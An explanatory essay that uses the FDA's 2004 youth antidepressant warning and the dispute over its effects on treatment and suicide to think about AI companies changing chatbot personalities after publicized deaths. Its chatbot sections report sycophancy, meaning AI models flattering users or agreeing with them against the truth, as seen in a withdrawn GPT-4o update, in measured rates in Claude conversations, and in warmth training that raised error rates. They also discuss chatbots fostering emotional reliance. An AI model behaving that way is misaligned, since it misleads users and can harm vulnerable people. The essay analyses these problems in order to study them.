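# Youth antidepressant warnings and what they teach about changing chatbot personalities after publicized harms

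## Chatbot personalities and why an old drug warning bears on them

On October 15, 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered antidepressant makers to add a boxed warning, the strongest warning the agency puts on a drug label. The agency explained in *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* (2004) that it acted because young people who took the drugs in trials had suicidal thoughts or behavior more often than those who took a placebo. Antidepressant prescriptions for young people then fell, and researchers still disagree about whether that decline led to more deaths.

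Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are programs that converse in ordinary language. During 2025, several families sued OpenAI over the suicides of relatives who had confided in ChatGPT, and the company trained newer versions to steer emotionally attached users back toward other people. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o, an older version that some subscribers prized for its warmth (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that new settings let users adjust warmth. It did not mention the deaths. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) that users who objected found the replacement cold.

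Both decisions raise the question of whether responding to a few visible harms can cause more harm that nobody sees, and how anyone would know. When a teenager dies, there is a date, a family and sometimes a transcript. There is no such record when a teenager's depression goes untreated because a label frightened the parents, or when a lonely adult's evenings get slightly worse after a software update. The adult's loss is an example of diffuse harm, a small loss to each of very many people, few of whom ever report it. But the people a warning saves are just as hard to identify, because their deaths never happened. Answering the question requires estimating the net effect, meaning all the benefits of a change minus all its harms, across everyone it affects.

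### How a company sets a personality

A chatbot's personality is the consistent way it talks to people. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns how to continue a text by training on huge amounts of human writing. The model can imitate almost any way of speaking, and the company that offers the chatbot narrows that range through further training and instructions.

Much of that further training draws on human ratings. People judge sample replies, and the company adjusts the model to make the kinds they prefer more likely. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the model for appropriate answers. Anthropic decides what counts as appropriate partly from human feedback and partly from material it generates to match its own idea of Claude's character. OpenAI also uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give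 ChatGPT's replies. In April 2025 those ratings contributed to an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said this happened because it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Presumably people had approved of replies that pleased them in the moment, and training then made such replies more common for all users.

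Companies also write down the behavior they want. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses directly in training. These documents are poor guides to what a chatbot does today, so an outsider has to test the chatbot to learn how it talks. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behavior, and adds that personality often needs different training techniques from, say, safety limits.

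Training one habit can also shift others. Askell and colleagues suggest that if Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even where that did not serve the person, the model might generalize and become more self-protective everywhere. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding of how training works. If they are right, a narrow fix made after a death could change conversations that have nothing to do with suicide.

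The remaining controls act on a finished model. The company can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, without retraining the model. Users can also adjust the style themselves. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that on December 19, 2025 OpenAI announced a group of style settings, including Warmth, which users can set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows a warmer and a cooler answer to a request for job interview tips. The warmer one opens with "You've got this" and urges the user to focus on a few strong stories. The cooler one lists company research, practiced answers and logistics in a neutral tone. OpenAI intends the cooler answer to be just as long and complete, which assumes that a user can change an answer's warmth without changing its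 substance.

### Warmth, sycophancy and emotional reliance

Distinguishing three terms makes that assumption easier to examine. Warmth is the care, friendliness and emotional closeness that a chatbot's replies express. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Emotional reliance is depending on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that displaces other people or harms daily life.

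A friendly reply may or may not be sycophantic, and the difference can be a single sentence. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the usual pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Both sample replies are friendly and praise the poem's details, so a grader who scored only for friendliness could hardly tell them apart. OpenAI accepts the one that also mentions the syllables and suggests an improvement, and rejects the one that only praises the poem.

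Anthropic has tried to measure sycophancy without reference to tone. It took about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier then checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The company reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Because Anthropic was grading its own product with its own software, the differences between topics are probably more reliable than the overall rate. They suggest that flattery is more common when people discuss their beliefs and feelings, which is also when they are likely to want warmth.

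People confuse warmth with sycophancy partly because the two often occur together in human speech. People who want to seem kind soften hard truths and tell white lies, and a model that learns from human writing may learn these habits along with the warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that idea on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote real chatbot replies to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content the same, trained the models on the result, and then asked factual questions. Wrong answers rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by about 12 when the user's message expressed sadness. However, their method for adding warmth included validating language, which already leans toward agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase friendliness causes by itself.

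OpenAI and Anthropic describe the connection between warmth and sycophancy differently. In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the two come from different behaviors in the model, and that OpenAI can train and test them independently. Anthropic sees more of a trade-off. It had several Claude models continue old conversations that might already have gone wrong, and counted how often each one corrected course. Haiku 4.5, which the company had trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic also found that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive to users. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, argues that frankness need not feel cold, and that telling someone a hard truth without harshness is itself a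 way to show care.

Emotional reliance is harder to see in a transcript than warmth or flattery because much of the evidence lies outside the chat, in whether the user still sees friends, sleeps and goes to work. A person can enjoy a warm chatbot every day without harm, or come to depend on a fairly neutral one. A link between warmth and reliance is still plausible, and in its Model Spec OpenAI tries to distinguish acceptable warmth from unacceptable warmth. When a user mentions feeling lonely, OpenAI approves of a reply that expresses sympathy and asks what would help, but rejects one in which the chatbot says that it wishes it could hold the user and that their talks make it happy.

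The line between engagement and reliance is partly a matter of judgment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) looks for potential signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic call reliance acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. A user who has dropped most friends for GPT-4o and is glad of it after thinking it over would worry OpenAI but might pass Anthropic's test, although Anthropic also wants Claude to show that it cares about people having other sources of support.

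OpenAI gives users more control over some parts of ChatGPT's personality than others. Warmth is a default that can shift with the tone of a conversation. The rule against sycophancy can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. Neither users nor outside developers can override the rule that ChatGPT must not undermine a user's relationships with other people. So a company can, at least in its written rules, let users choose how warm a chatbot is and still prohibit the behavior it considers dangerous.

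### Relative and absolute risk

The FDA based its antidepressant warning on pooled data from 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. On average, about 4 in 100 of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, which the agency counts together as suicidality, compared with 2 in 100 of those on a placebo. The relative risk is 4 divided by 2, so the risk doubled. The absolute difference is 4 minus 2, so 2 more young people in every 100 had suicidal thoughts or behavior. Both descriptions are correct, though they sound very different. No one in the trials died by suicide.

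Weighing a harm against a benefit requires the absolute increase in risk, not just the fact that the risk doubled. Two more cases in 100 is one more case for every 50 young people who take the drug. If the trial rates held in ordinary practice, a warning that kept 50 young people off antidepressants would spare one of them an episode of suicidality, and all 50 would lose whatever good the drug would have done. That would be worthwhile if the drug does little, but it could be very harmful if the drug lifts many patients out of severe depression.

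OpenAI has published only some of the figures needed to do this arithmetic for ChatGPT. It estimated that its October 2025 update cut replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use, but it did not publish the rates before and after, so the absolute change cannot be calculated. It also estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring, that would be 750,000 people. The company cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in method can change the numbers considerably.

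### What is in dispute, and the steps a company has to take

Researchers disagree about whether the drug warnings frightened patients away from treatment and so led to more suicide attempts or deaths. The effects of changing a chatbot's personality are at least as uncertain. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that some isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that others might grieve its loss as they would a friend's. She gave no numbers for either group. Anthropic's constitution treats excessive caution as a risk as real as harmfulness, but it does not measure the harm that such caution causes.

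The parallel is also loose in places. The FDA left the drugs on sale and changed what doctors and families knew about them, so each family could still decide. A company that retrains its chatbot changes the product for everyone who uses it, including people who were never at risk. The FDA had placebo-controlled trials to go on, whereas a company facing a lawsuit may have little more than one person's conversations and nothing to compare them with. What carries over is the problem of counting on both sides, and a company that takes it seriously has to work through several steps:

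1. Establish what the antidepressant warnings did to treatment, suicide attempts and deaths, and how other public safety alarms turned out.
2. Judge what a publicized death shows about the chatbot, given that some users of any popular product will die by suicide whatever the product does.
3. Estimate what warmth gives users and what they lose without it.
4. Find out whether training can remove flattery and error while leaving the warmth.
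5. Choose what to change and for whom, and decide how to announce it.
6. Weigh rare deaths against small losses to a great many people.
7. Measure the net effect once the change is in place.

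## The antidepressant warnings, the trials behind them and the fall in treatment

The FDA issued its warnings in stages, so doctors and parents heard about the risk for more than a year before any label carried a boxed warning. British regulators acted first, ruling out paroxetine (sold as Paxil) for patients under 18 in May 2003 after trials linked it to suicidality (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*). The FDA followed in June, and by October 2004 it had made five public statements (Busch, Frank and colleagues, 2010, *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*). It widened the warning again in 2007.

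| Date | Drugs and ages | What the FDA announced |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 2003 | Paroxetine, under 18 | Doctors should not use it for depression at this age. Three trials had failed to show that it worked better than a placebo. |
| October 27, 2003 | Eight antidepressants, under 18 | The agency could not rule out a higher risk with any of them. Only fluoxetine (Prozac) had proved effective in depressed children. High-risk patients needed close supervision at the start. |
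| March 22, 2004 | Ten antidepressants | Manufacturers had to put a warning statement on their labels. Doctors should monitor patients. |
| September 16, 2004 | All antidepressants, under 18 | The agency was preparing stronger labels, after its advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning. |
| October 15, 2004 | 36 drugs, under 18 | Manufacturers had to add the boxed warning, which appeared on labels from 2005. |
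| May 2007 | All antidepressants, under 25 | The box now covered young adults, and noted that depression itself goes with a higher risk of suicide. |

With the boxed warning, the FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients for worsening symptoms or changes in behavior, especially in the first months of treatment and whenever the dose changed. According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, a review of the pediatrician's role, the agency recommended seven visits in about three months: one a week for four weeks, one every other week for the next four, and one at 12 weeks.

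The boxed warning did not include a sentence about the dangers of depression itself until more than two years after the 2004 order. On the day of the order, the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an advocacy group, supported close monitoring but complained in *FDA Announcement on Black Box Warning Label for Antidepressants Used With Children* (2004) that the box left out the risk of untreated illness. Until the sentence was added, a parent who read only the box would not have learned that going without the drug also carried risks.

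### What the trials could and could not show

Hammad and colleagues published the analysis behind the boxed warning in 2006. The 24 short trials it covered were not designed to measure suicidality, and the researchers who ran them recorded it inconsistently. For example, the original article on Study 329, a paroxetine trial, listed five suicidal events among patients on the drug, mostly under the label "emotional lability." To get a consistent count, the FDA had a panel of suicide experts at Columbia University reread and classify the adverse event reports. The panel did not know which patients had taken the drug, so that knowledge could not bias its judgments. It found eight suicidal events among the paroxetine patients in Study 329. Spielmans and colleagues report that researchers who later reviewed the raw case records found ten.

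The FDA acted on the doubled risk, 4% against 2%, that came from pooling the recoded events. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) give the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98, so the data are consistent with anything from a 28% increase to nearly a tripling. Spielmans and colleagues cite a slightly lower figure from the FDA's review, an odds ratio of 1.71 across 23 trials. The confidence intervals for both estimates lie wholly above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

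Most of the events were suicidal thoughts, and researchers disagree about how much those matter. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Dawson and Pies (2026) object that combining thoughts with attempts obscures the gravest danger, because thoughts predict later suicide poorly. Spielmans and colleagues answer that suicidal thoughts do predict later attempts among adolescents. Both can be right, because teenagers with suicidal thoughts make more attempts as a group than those without them, even though most never make one. The increase in the trials is therefore a real warning sign, but nobody can convert it into a number of deaths.

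The pattern also appeared in a large trial funded by the US government, which makes it hard to blame on careless work by drug companies. In the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, 439 depressed teenagers received fluoxetine, a placebo, cognitive behavioral therapy, or both fluoxetine and therapy. Over the first 12 weeks, 10 of the 109 on fluoxetine alone had a suicidal event, compared with 3 of the 112 on a placebo. There were 5 events in each of the two groups that received therapy. The difference between fluoxetine and placebo was statistically significant, although it amounted to only seven patients.

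The choice of participants limits all this evidence. Dawson and Pies write that the vast majority of company-funded trials exclude patients who are actively suicidal, to reduce legal and medical liability. This could hide harm, because the absence of suicides among some 4,400 low-risk patients who saw clinicians regularly is weak evidence that the drugs are safe for a much sicker child who sees a doctor less often. It could also hide a benefit. Patients who enter a trial without suicidal thoughts cannot lose them, so the trial can detect an increase in suicidality much more easily than a decrease. The trials were also short, and Lu and colleagues note that starting an antidepressant may bring a brief rise in suicidal thoughts and behavior among the young. A trial that stops after a few weeks covers that period but misses any later protection.

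Psychiatric Times mentions another possible bias, that patients on medication may have reported suicidal behavior more readily, either because they had become more talkative or because other side effects had drawn attention to them. Blind recoding cannot correct for this because the panel could classify only what someone had already written down.

The drugs' benefits were modest too. In Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*, which appeared when the FDA extended the box in 2007, the psychologist David Antonuccio cited a new analysis of 27 trials in young people. Of those with major depression, 61% had responded to treatment and 50% to a placebo. That is 11 more in every 100 who improved, compared with about 2 more in every 100 with suicidality. David Brent, a child psychiatrist who worked on the analysis, stressed that many more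 patients benefit than are harmed. Antonuccio thought the benefit was small enough that families should hear about less risky treatments first. Subtracting the figure for harm from the figure for benefit would require deciding how much relief from depression makes up for one episode of suicidal thinking.

Among adults, the effect of antidepressants on suicidality varied with age. The FDA's advisers reviewed 295 trials with 77,000 adults before recommending the 2007 extension. Antidepressants led to about five extra cases of suicidality per 1,000 patients aged 18 to 24, made roughly no difference for those aged 25 to 64, and led to six fewer cases per 1,000 among those aged 65 and over. A 40-year-old who gave up treatment because of the boxed warning was avoiding a risk that the trials had not found at that age.

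### How far antidepressant use fell

Antidepressant use among young Americans was rising before 2003, so the measured size of the later fall depends on whether researchers compare it with use just before the warnings or with the level use would have reached had the rise continued. Lu and colleagues made the second comparison using an interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after a dated event without a randomized control group. They used records from 11 health plans covering about 7.5 million people aged 10 to 64, and fitted a trend to the data from 2000 to September 2003. They then projected that trend forward, leaving out the five quarters in which the warnings and publicity arrived.

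By the last quarter of 2006, antidepressant use was 31.0% below the projection among adolescents aged 10 to 17 and 24.3% below it among young adults aged 18 to 29, whom the FDA's warnings did not yet cover. The adolescent shortfall was 0.70 percentage points. Together, the two adolescent figures imply that about 1.6% of adolescents filled a prescription that quarter, compared with about 2.3% projected from the earlier trend.

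Spielmans and colleagues argue that the percentages mislead because the change was less than one percentage point and use leveled off rather than plummeted. Their objection about size is weak, because most adolescents would never have taken an antidepressant under any label, and use was still 31% lower than the earlier trend predicted. Their objection about leveling off is stronger, because part of that 31% is predicted growth that didn't happen. Nobody knows whether use would have kept growing without the warnings, or whether the additional patients would have needed the drug.

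The warnings seem to have kept young people from starting treatment more than they made patients stop. Busch, Frank and Martin (2011) linked the decline to new episodes of care rather than continuing ones. They also found that children of college-educated parents were more likely than other children to take antidepressants before the warnings and less likely afterward. This reversal may have happened because college-educated parents followed health news more closely.

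The boxed warning may not have been the main cause of the fall in prescribing. In *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, Busch and her co-authors followed 22,689 new episodes of depression in privately insured children aged 5 to 17. The share who received an antidepressant within 30 days of diagnosis peaked at 26% in the months after the first statement and ended at 21%. The decline began before the FDA ordered the boxed warning. They also cite Nemeroff and colleagues, who dated the fall in prescribing to between February and July 2004. Patient Care Online's *Antidepressant Black-Box Warnings Alter Pediatric Prescribing* puts that drop at 18.6%. Lu and colleagues found no further abrupt fall in any age group when the FDA extended the warning in 2007.

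Doctors responded to the content of the warnings as well as to the alarm. Among children who received an antidepressant, the share on paroxetine fell from 20% to 8% after the June 2003 statement. The share on fluoxetine, the only drug the FDA had singled out as effective, rose from 13% to 28% by 2005. Fluoxetine had not been popular despite existing evidence for it, so the FDA's endorsement probably mattered. But fluoxetine gained fewer patients than the other drugs lost, and some children who might have switched to it received no drug.

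### Diagnosis, therapy and monitoring

Fewer prescriptions would have been acceptable if doctors had monitored the remaining patients more closely and sent the others to therapy. The most thorough attempt to find out whether this happened is a systematic review by Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. They found 34 studies of depression care and suicide-related outcomes after the warnings and accepted 11 whose designs could separate an abrupt change from an existing trend. Soumerai was also a senior author of Lu's study, so the review and that study are not independent.

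The warnings did little to increase monitoring. *FDA Black-Box Warnings on Antidepressants Linked to Reduced Treatment* (Halsey, 2024), which summarizes the review, reports that fewer than 5% of young patients saw a clinician as often as the FDA recommended, and that the rate was the same before the warnings. Only one of the 11 studies measured this, so the reviewers, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, urge caution. But Busch and her co-authors (2010) had used a much lower standard, at least two outpatient visits in the first 30 days on the drug, and also found no significant change. They suggest that visits cost too much and that there were too few child psychiatrists.

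The reviewers found that care for depression shrank more broadly. Across four studies with more than 12 million children and adolescents, visits and diagnoses fell by 20% to 45%, and antidepressant treatment fell by 20% to 50%. A warning about a drug does not make anyone less depressed, so diagnoses may have fallen because some parents stopped raising the subject, or because some doctors saw less point in recording an illness they had become reluctant to treat. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

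Libby and colleagues followed insured patients through 2007 and found that the share of new cases receiving psychotherapy rose slightly, but only among adults. In the passages that Disabled World quotes, they conclude that other care did not make up for the lost prescriptions in children or young adults, and that the fall in diagnoses persisted.

### Whether the sickest patients lost treatment

These losses would matter less if they fell on children who hardly needed the drugs. *Long-Run Trends in Antidepressant Use Among Youths* (Kafali et al., 2018) tested this using a national household survey of 75,819 children aged 5 to 17. Parents answered 13 questions about how their child was coping at home, at school and with other people, and the researchers counted a score of 16 or more out of 52 as severe impairment. Antidepressant use was about half a percentage point lower in 2004–2007 than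 in 2002–2003. The fall was statistically significant among children without severe impairment but not among those with it. By 2009, 2.26% of all children were using antidepressants, close to the 2003 level of 2.29%.

Spielmans and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors reacted sensibly, cutting back where the need was least. Kafali and colleagues agree, but were more worried by the recovery, which they thought might mean people were forgetting the risk. They proposed updating the warning more often. Soumerai wants the FDA to consider removing the boxed warning.

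But the absence of a significant fall among severely impaired children is weaker evidence than it sounds. That group was less than a quarter the size of the less impaired group, so the survey was worse at detecting a change in it. Its estimated change was still a fall, and the difference between the two groups' estimates is well within the margin of error. Severely impaired children were also about seven times as likely to take an antidepressant. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, use among them fell by about one percentage point, compared with 0.3 among the rest. The true fall could be zero, or it could be larger than the fall in the less impaired group. Busch, Frank and Martin did find declines in both groups, with the less impaired children stopping sooner. The impairment scale also does not measure depression, and a child can score high on it for reasons that no antidepressant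 would help.

Valluri and colleagues, whose study Spielmans and colleagues describe in detail, studied 40,309 young people with newly diagnosed depression. The share who took an antidepressant within six months fell from 42% to 35% after the March 2004 advisory, but the decline was significant only for the milder diagnoses, not for major depressive disorder. The share who received psychotherapy rose from 64% to 67%, and the share who received it without any drug rose from 37% to 44%. The warning may therefore have moved some patients with milder illness from antidepressants to psychotherapy.

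Three differences in method explain much of the conflict with the review:

- **The baseline.** Soumerai and colleagues accepted only studies that could detect a break from an earlier trend. Kafali and colleagues compared levels. If use would otherwise have kept rising, a return to the 2003 level by 2009 still leaves a shortfall against the trend. Lu and colleagues also saw adolescent use recover somewhat after 2008, although in their health plans it stayed below its 2004 level.
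- **The starting date.** Valluri's data begin in July 2003, after the FDA's first statement, and the "before" period includes the October advisory. Some of the reaction had probably already happened. With so short a run-up, it is also hard to tell whether therapy was rising anyway.
- **The people counted.** Valluri and colleagues studied only young people with a diagnosis. Suppose that 100 children would have received a diagnosis before the warnings and 80 did afterwards, a fall at the low end of the review's range. Therapy for 64% of the 100 reaches 64 children, and therapy for 67% of the 80 reaches about 54. The share goes up while the number of children in therapy goes down.

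The last difference matters most for judging harm, because studies that start from a diagnosis miss children who never receive one. The evidence is consistent with doctors treating the patients they saw fairly sensibly while fewer patients reached them. It does not show how many of the missing patients were seriously ill.

### Adults the warning did not address

Spillover is the effect of a safety measure on people it was not aimed at. In the 11 health plans, antidepressant use among adults aged 30 to 64 ended up 14.5% below its projected level. That is less than half the percentage drop among adolescents, but adults are far more likely to take these drugs and there are many more of them. Based on the plans' membership in late 2006, about 7,600 fewer adolescents, 17,000 fewer young adults and 80,000 fewer adults aged 30 to 64 used antidepressants in one quarter than projected. If the projections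 are right, roughly three in four of the people who went without an antidepressant were in an age group that no version of the boxed warning has covered.

*Pediatric antidepressant use after the black-box warning* (Busch and Barry, 2009) reported a sharp decline in antidepressant use across all ages. Kafali and colleagues, however, found in a household survey that adult use was significantly higher after the warnings than before. The two results could be compatible if adult use rose more slowly than its earlier trend, but Lu and colleagues describe a sudden decrease, which the survey does not show. Lu and colleagues studied members of particular health plans, while the survey sampled people across the country who lived outside institutions, and this may account for some of the disagreement. It is plausible that the warnings also reduced use among adults, and the effect may have been large,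 but its size is less certain than that of the fall among adolescents, which every data set shows in the first years.

In October 2007, Japan's health ministry ordered a similar caution about young people added to antidepressant labels. Ogino and Schmidt (2020), in *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, compared insurance claims before and after the change. Average prescribing rose among people aged 10 to 24, the group the caution was about, and fell only among men aged 25 to 74. The claims database grew several times over during the study, so some of the change may reflect who joined it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a warning will reduce prescribing in the group it concerns.

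### The label and the headlines

Most parents heard about the warning in the news before they saw it on a package. Lu and colleagues quote two headlines from September 14, 2004, a month before the FDA ordered the boxed warning: "FDA links drugs to being suicidal" in the New York Times and "FDA confirms antidepressants raise children's suicide risk" in the Washington Post. The Post's headline went beyond the trial evidence, because nobody in the trials had died by suicide. Soumerai told Transforming Health (2014) that many reports had exaggerated the warnings.

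Colleen Barry and Susan Busch examined 167 newspaper and television stories about the warnings and judged that 97.6% correctly described the link between antidepressants and suicidality, according to HealthDay. But the stories often left out the accompanying advice, such as the need for monitoring. The FDA had put that advice in its press releases, and Barry and Busch concluded, in Psychiatric News' *Media Gave Incomplete Story on Antidepressant Warnings*, that this was not enough to get it into the news. A parent could learn from an accurate story that the drug was dangerous but not what to do about it. That fits what happened in clinics, where prescribing changed without a change in monitoring.

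The effect of the FDA's warnings can't be separated from that of the news coverage. Each FDA statement set off news stories, and both reached the whole country at once, so there is no group of families who received the warnings without the coverage. Lu and colleagues treat the period from late 2003 to the end of 2004 as a single event. Other boxed warnings hint that publicity matters. Kafali and colleagues point out that warnings on drugs for attention deficit disorder in children, and on antipsychotics for people with Parkinson's disease, did not reduce use, possibly because no media campaign accompanied them. But those drugs treat different illnesses and carry different risks, and patients may have had fewer alternatives. The 31% shortfall among adolescents is an estimate for the advisories, the boxed warning and the coverage combined, and it is not known how much of it a label change without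 publicity would have produced.

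## Whether the warnings raised suicide attempts and deaths

Treatment for depression among young Americans fell after the FDA's warnings, but that alone does not show that more of them attempted or died by suicide. The drugs carried their own risk, and some of the young people who went without them may have had little need of them. Researchers had no unwarned families to use as a comparison, so most have compared rates before and after the warnings. They have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes from the same death records.

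### How an interrupted time series works

The main evidence of harm comes from interrupted time series, the method that produced the 31% shortfall in adolescent antidepressant use. A researcher who applies it to suicide takes these steps:

1. Collect the suicide rate at regular intervals for several years before and after the warnings.
2. Set aside the months in which the warnings arrived, since people reacted to them at different times.
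3. Fit a line to the earlier points and extend it past the warnings, as an estimate of what would have happened without them.
4. Fit a second line to the later points.
5. Compare the two lines, which can differ by a sudden jump, a change in slope or both.

In its simplest form, one equation does all the fitting:

rate = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the warnings

The last two terms are zero until the warnings, and "after" equals 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the old trend, c is the size of the jump, and d is the change in slope. Researchers usually also correct for seasonal patterns and for similarity between neighboring points. Ignoring that similarity would make the result look more certain than it is.

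The method handles slow changes well, because a cause that was already pushing the rate steadily up or down is part of the old trend and won't show up as a false jump. But it can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. It also relies on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which becomes harder to believe with every year of projection.

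### Drug poisonings in 11 health plans

In 2014, Lu and colleagues used this method to look for suicide attempts in the same 11 health plans where they had measured the fall in prescribing. Insurance records often don't show whether an injury was deliberate, so the researchers used hospital or emergency room treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind) as a proxy for suicide attempts.

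In the last quarter of 2006, these poisonings were 21.7% above the projection among adolescents and 33.7% above it among young adults. Because the events are rare, the absolute increases were small: 2 more poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and 4 more per 100,000 young adults. That came to about 77 more poisonings in the quarter among the plans' 2.5 million young members. The estimated increase among older adults was 5.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

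Suicides did not change in any age group, but there were so few among adolescents that even a substantial increase could have gone unnoticed. The adolescent suicide rate varied between about 0.3 and 0.8 per 100,000 per quarter, or roughly three to nine deaths in a group of 1.1 million.

The results for each sex are harder to square with the idea that lost treatment caused the poisonings:

| Group | Antidepressant use against projection | Poisonings against projection | Extra poisonings per 100,000 |
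|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 10–17 | −34.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 0.3 |
| Boys, 10–17 | −26.2% | +104.3% | 3.9 |
| Women, 18–29 | −25.4% | +35.9% | 5.1 |
| Men, 18–29 | −20.7% | +33.8% | 3.2 |

Antidepressant use fell more among girls than boys, yet poisonings hardly changed among girls and doubled among boys. About 22 boys in one quarter account for almost the whole adolescent increase. The boys who went without drugs may have been sicker than the girls who did, but the study followed rates in whole populations, so it could not show whether any of the poisoned boys had gone without treatment.

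### Whether the poisonings were suicide attempts

The BMJ, which had published the study, later printed seven critical letters about it. Peter Doshi, a BMJ editor, reported in the journal's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) that the proxy drew particular criticism. Two measures of how well such a proxy works are its sensitivity, the share of real suicide attempts it catches, and its positive predictive value, the share of the events it catches that are real suicide attempts.

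Lu and colleagues cited an earlier validation study in which their proxy for suicide attempts had a sensitivity of 38.3% and a predictive value of 79.7%. They argued that a proxy that misses most attempts must understate the increase. That is reasonable for the number of additional attempts, but the percentage increase could still be right if the proxy caught the same share of attempts before and after the warnings.

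The predictive value is the bigger problem. Catherine Barber and Matthew Miller, who had worked on the validation study, replied with Deborah Azrael that the proxy was poor. As Spielmans and colleagues recount, the 79.7% predictive value came from patients in British Columbia. Among the study's American patients, it was 67.2%, so about a third of the poisonings were not suicide attempts. Lu's figures imply a projected rate of about 9 poisonings per 100,000 adolescents in the quarter. If about 3 of those 9 were not suicide attempts, a rise from 3 to 5 per 100,000 in accidents and recreational use would account for the entire increase.

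Such a rise was plausible at the time. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, pointed out in Psychiatric News' *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014) that unintentional poisonings from stimulants had recently increased greatly. Lu and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a growing epidemic of drug misuse would be part of the old trend, whereas the poisonings they measured had changed abruptly. Their argument holds only if misuse had been growing at a steady pace.

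When the researchers counted poisonings by all drugs, they still found an increase of 13.9% among adolescents, but none among young adults, whose increase had been larger on the original measure. Barber and her co-authors also cited five other data sources that showed no increase in suicide attempts or deaths among young people. Lu and colleagues acknowledged in reply that studies like theirs can be interpreted in different ways, but defended their own interpretation. The poisonings probably did increase, but the evidence that suicide attempts also increased is weak.

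### The estimate of nearly 6,000 deaths

The health plans were too small to show a change in suicides, so *Increases in Suicide Deaths Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (Lu, Penfold and colleagues, 2020) used national death certificates. It fitted a trend to 1990–2002, left out 2003 and 2004, and compared the projection with actual suicide deaths from 2005 on.

Among people aged 10 to 19, the suicide rate fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002, then rose to 4.4 in 2005 and 7.2 in 2017. Among those aged 20 to 24, it fell from 15.1 to 12.3, then rose to 12.4 in 2005 and 17.0 in 2017. In the model, the immediate jump was 0.49 deaths per 100,000 adolescents and 2.07 per 100,000 young adults, both statistically significant. Adding up the gaps between the actual and projected rates from 2005 through 2010 gave 2,365 excess deaths among adolescents and 3,593 among young adults, or 5,958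 in all.

At least at first, most of that excess reflects a projected decline that did not happen. In 2005, the young adult rate was almost the same as in 2002. The adolescent rate was 0.2 higher than in 2002, but about 0.7 higher than if the earlier decline of 0.18 a year had continued. A decline at that pace would have brought adolescent suicide to zero by about 2025, so it had to slow eventually. The number of excess deaths depends heavily on whether it would have slowed before 2010 even without the warnings.

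There are signs that the decline in suicides had already stopped before the warnings. The 2014 study by Lu and colleagues cited government figures showing that suicides among people aged 10 to 34 rose gradually from 1999 to 2010, with no sudden break around the time of the warnings. Their 2020 study covered a narrower age range, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other, but the earlier one fits poorly with a steady decline that the warnings reversed.

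Lu and colleagues considered several other explanations for the reversal. They set aside the recession because it began in 2007, after the trend had turned, and opioids because overdose deaths had been climbing steeply while suicides were still falling. They cited research that found smartphones had little or no effect on youth suicide. They also checked accidental deaths among adolescents, which continued to decline. This makes a general rise in injuries unlikely, but it can't exclude a cause that affects suicide alone. They wrote that a single study of this kind can't establish causality, and that the sharp increase after 2012 is hard to attribute to one policy.

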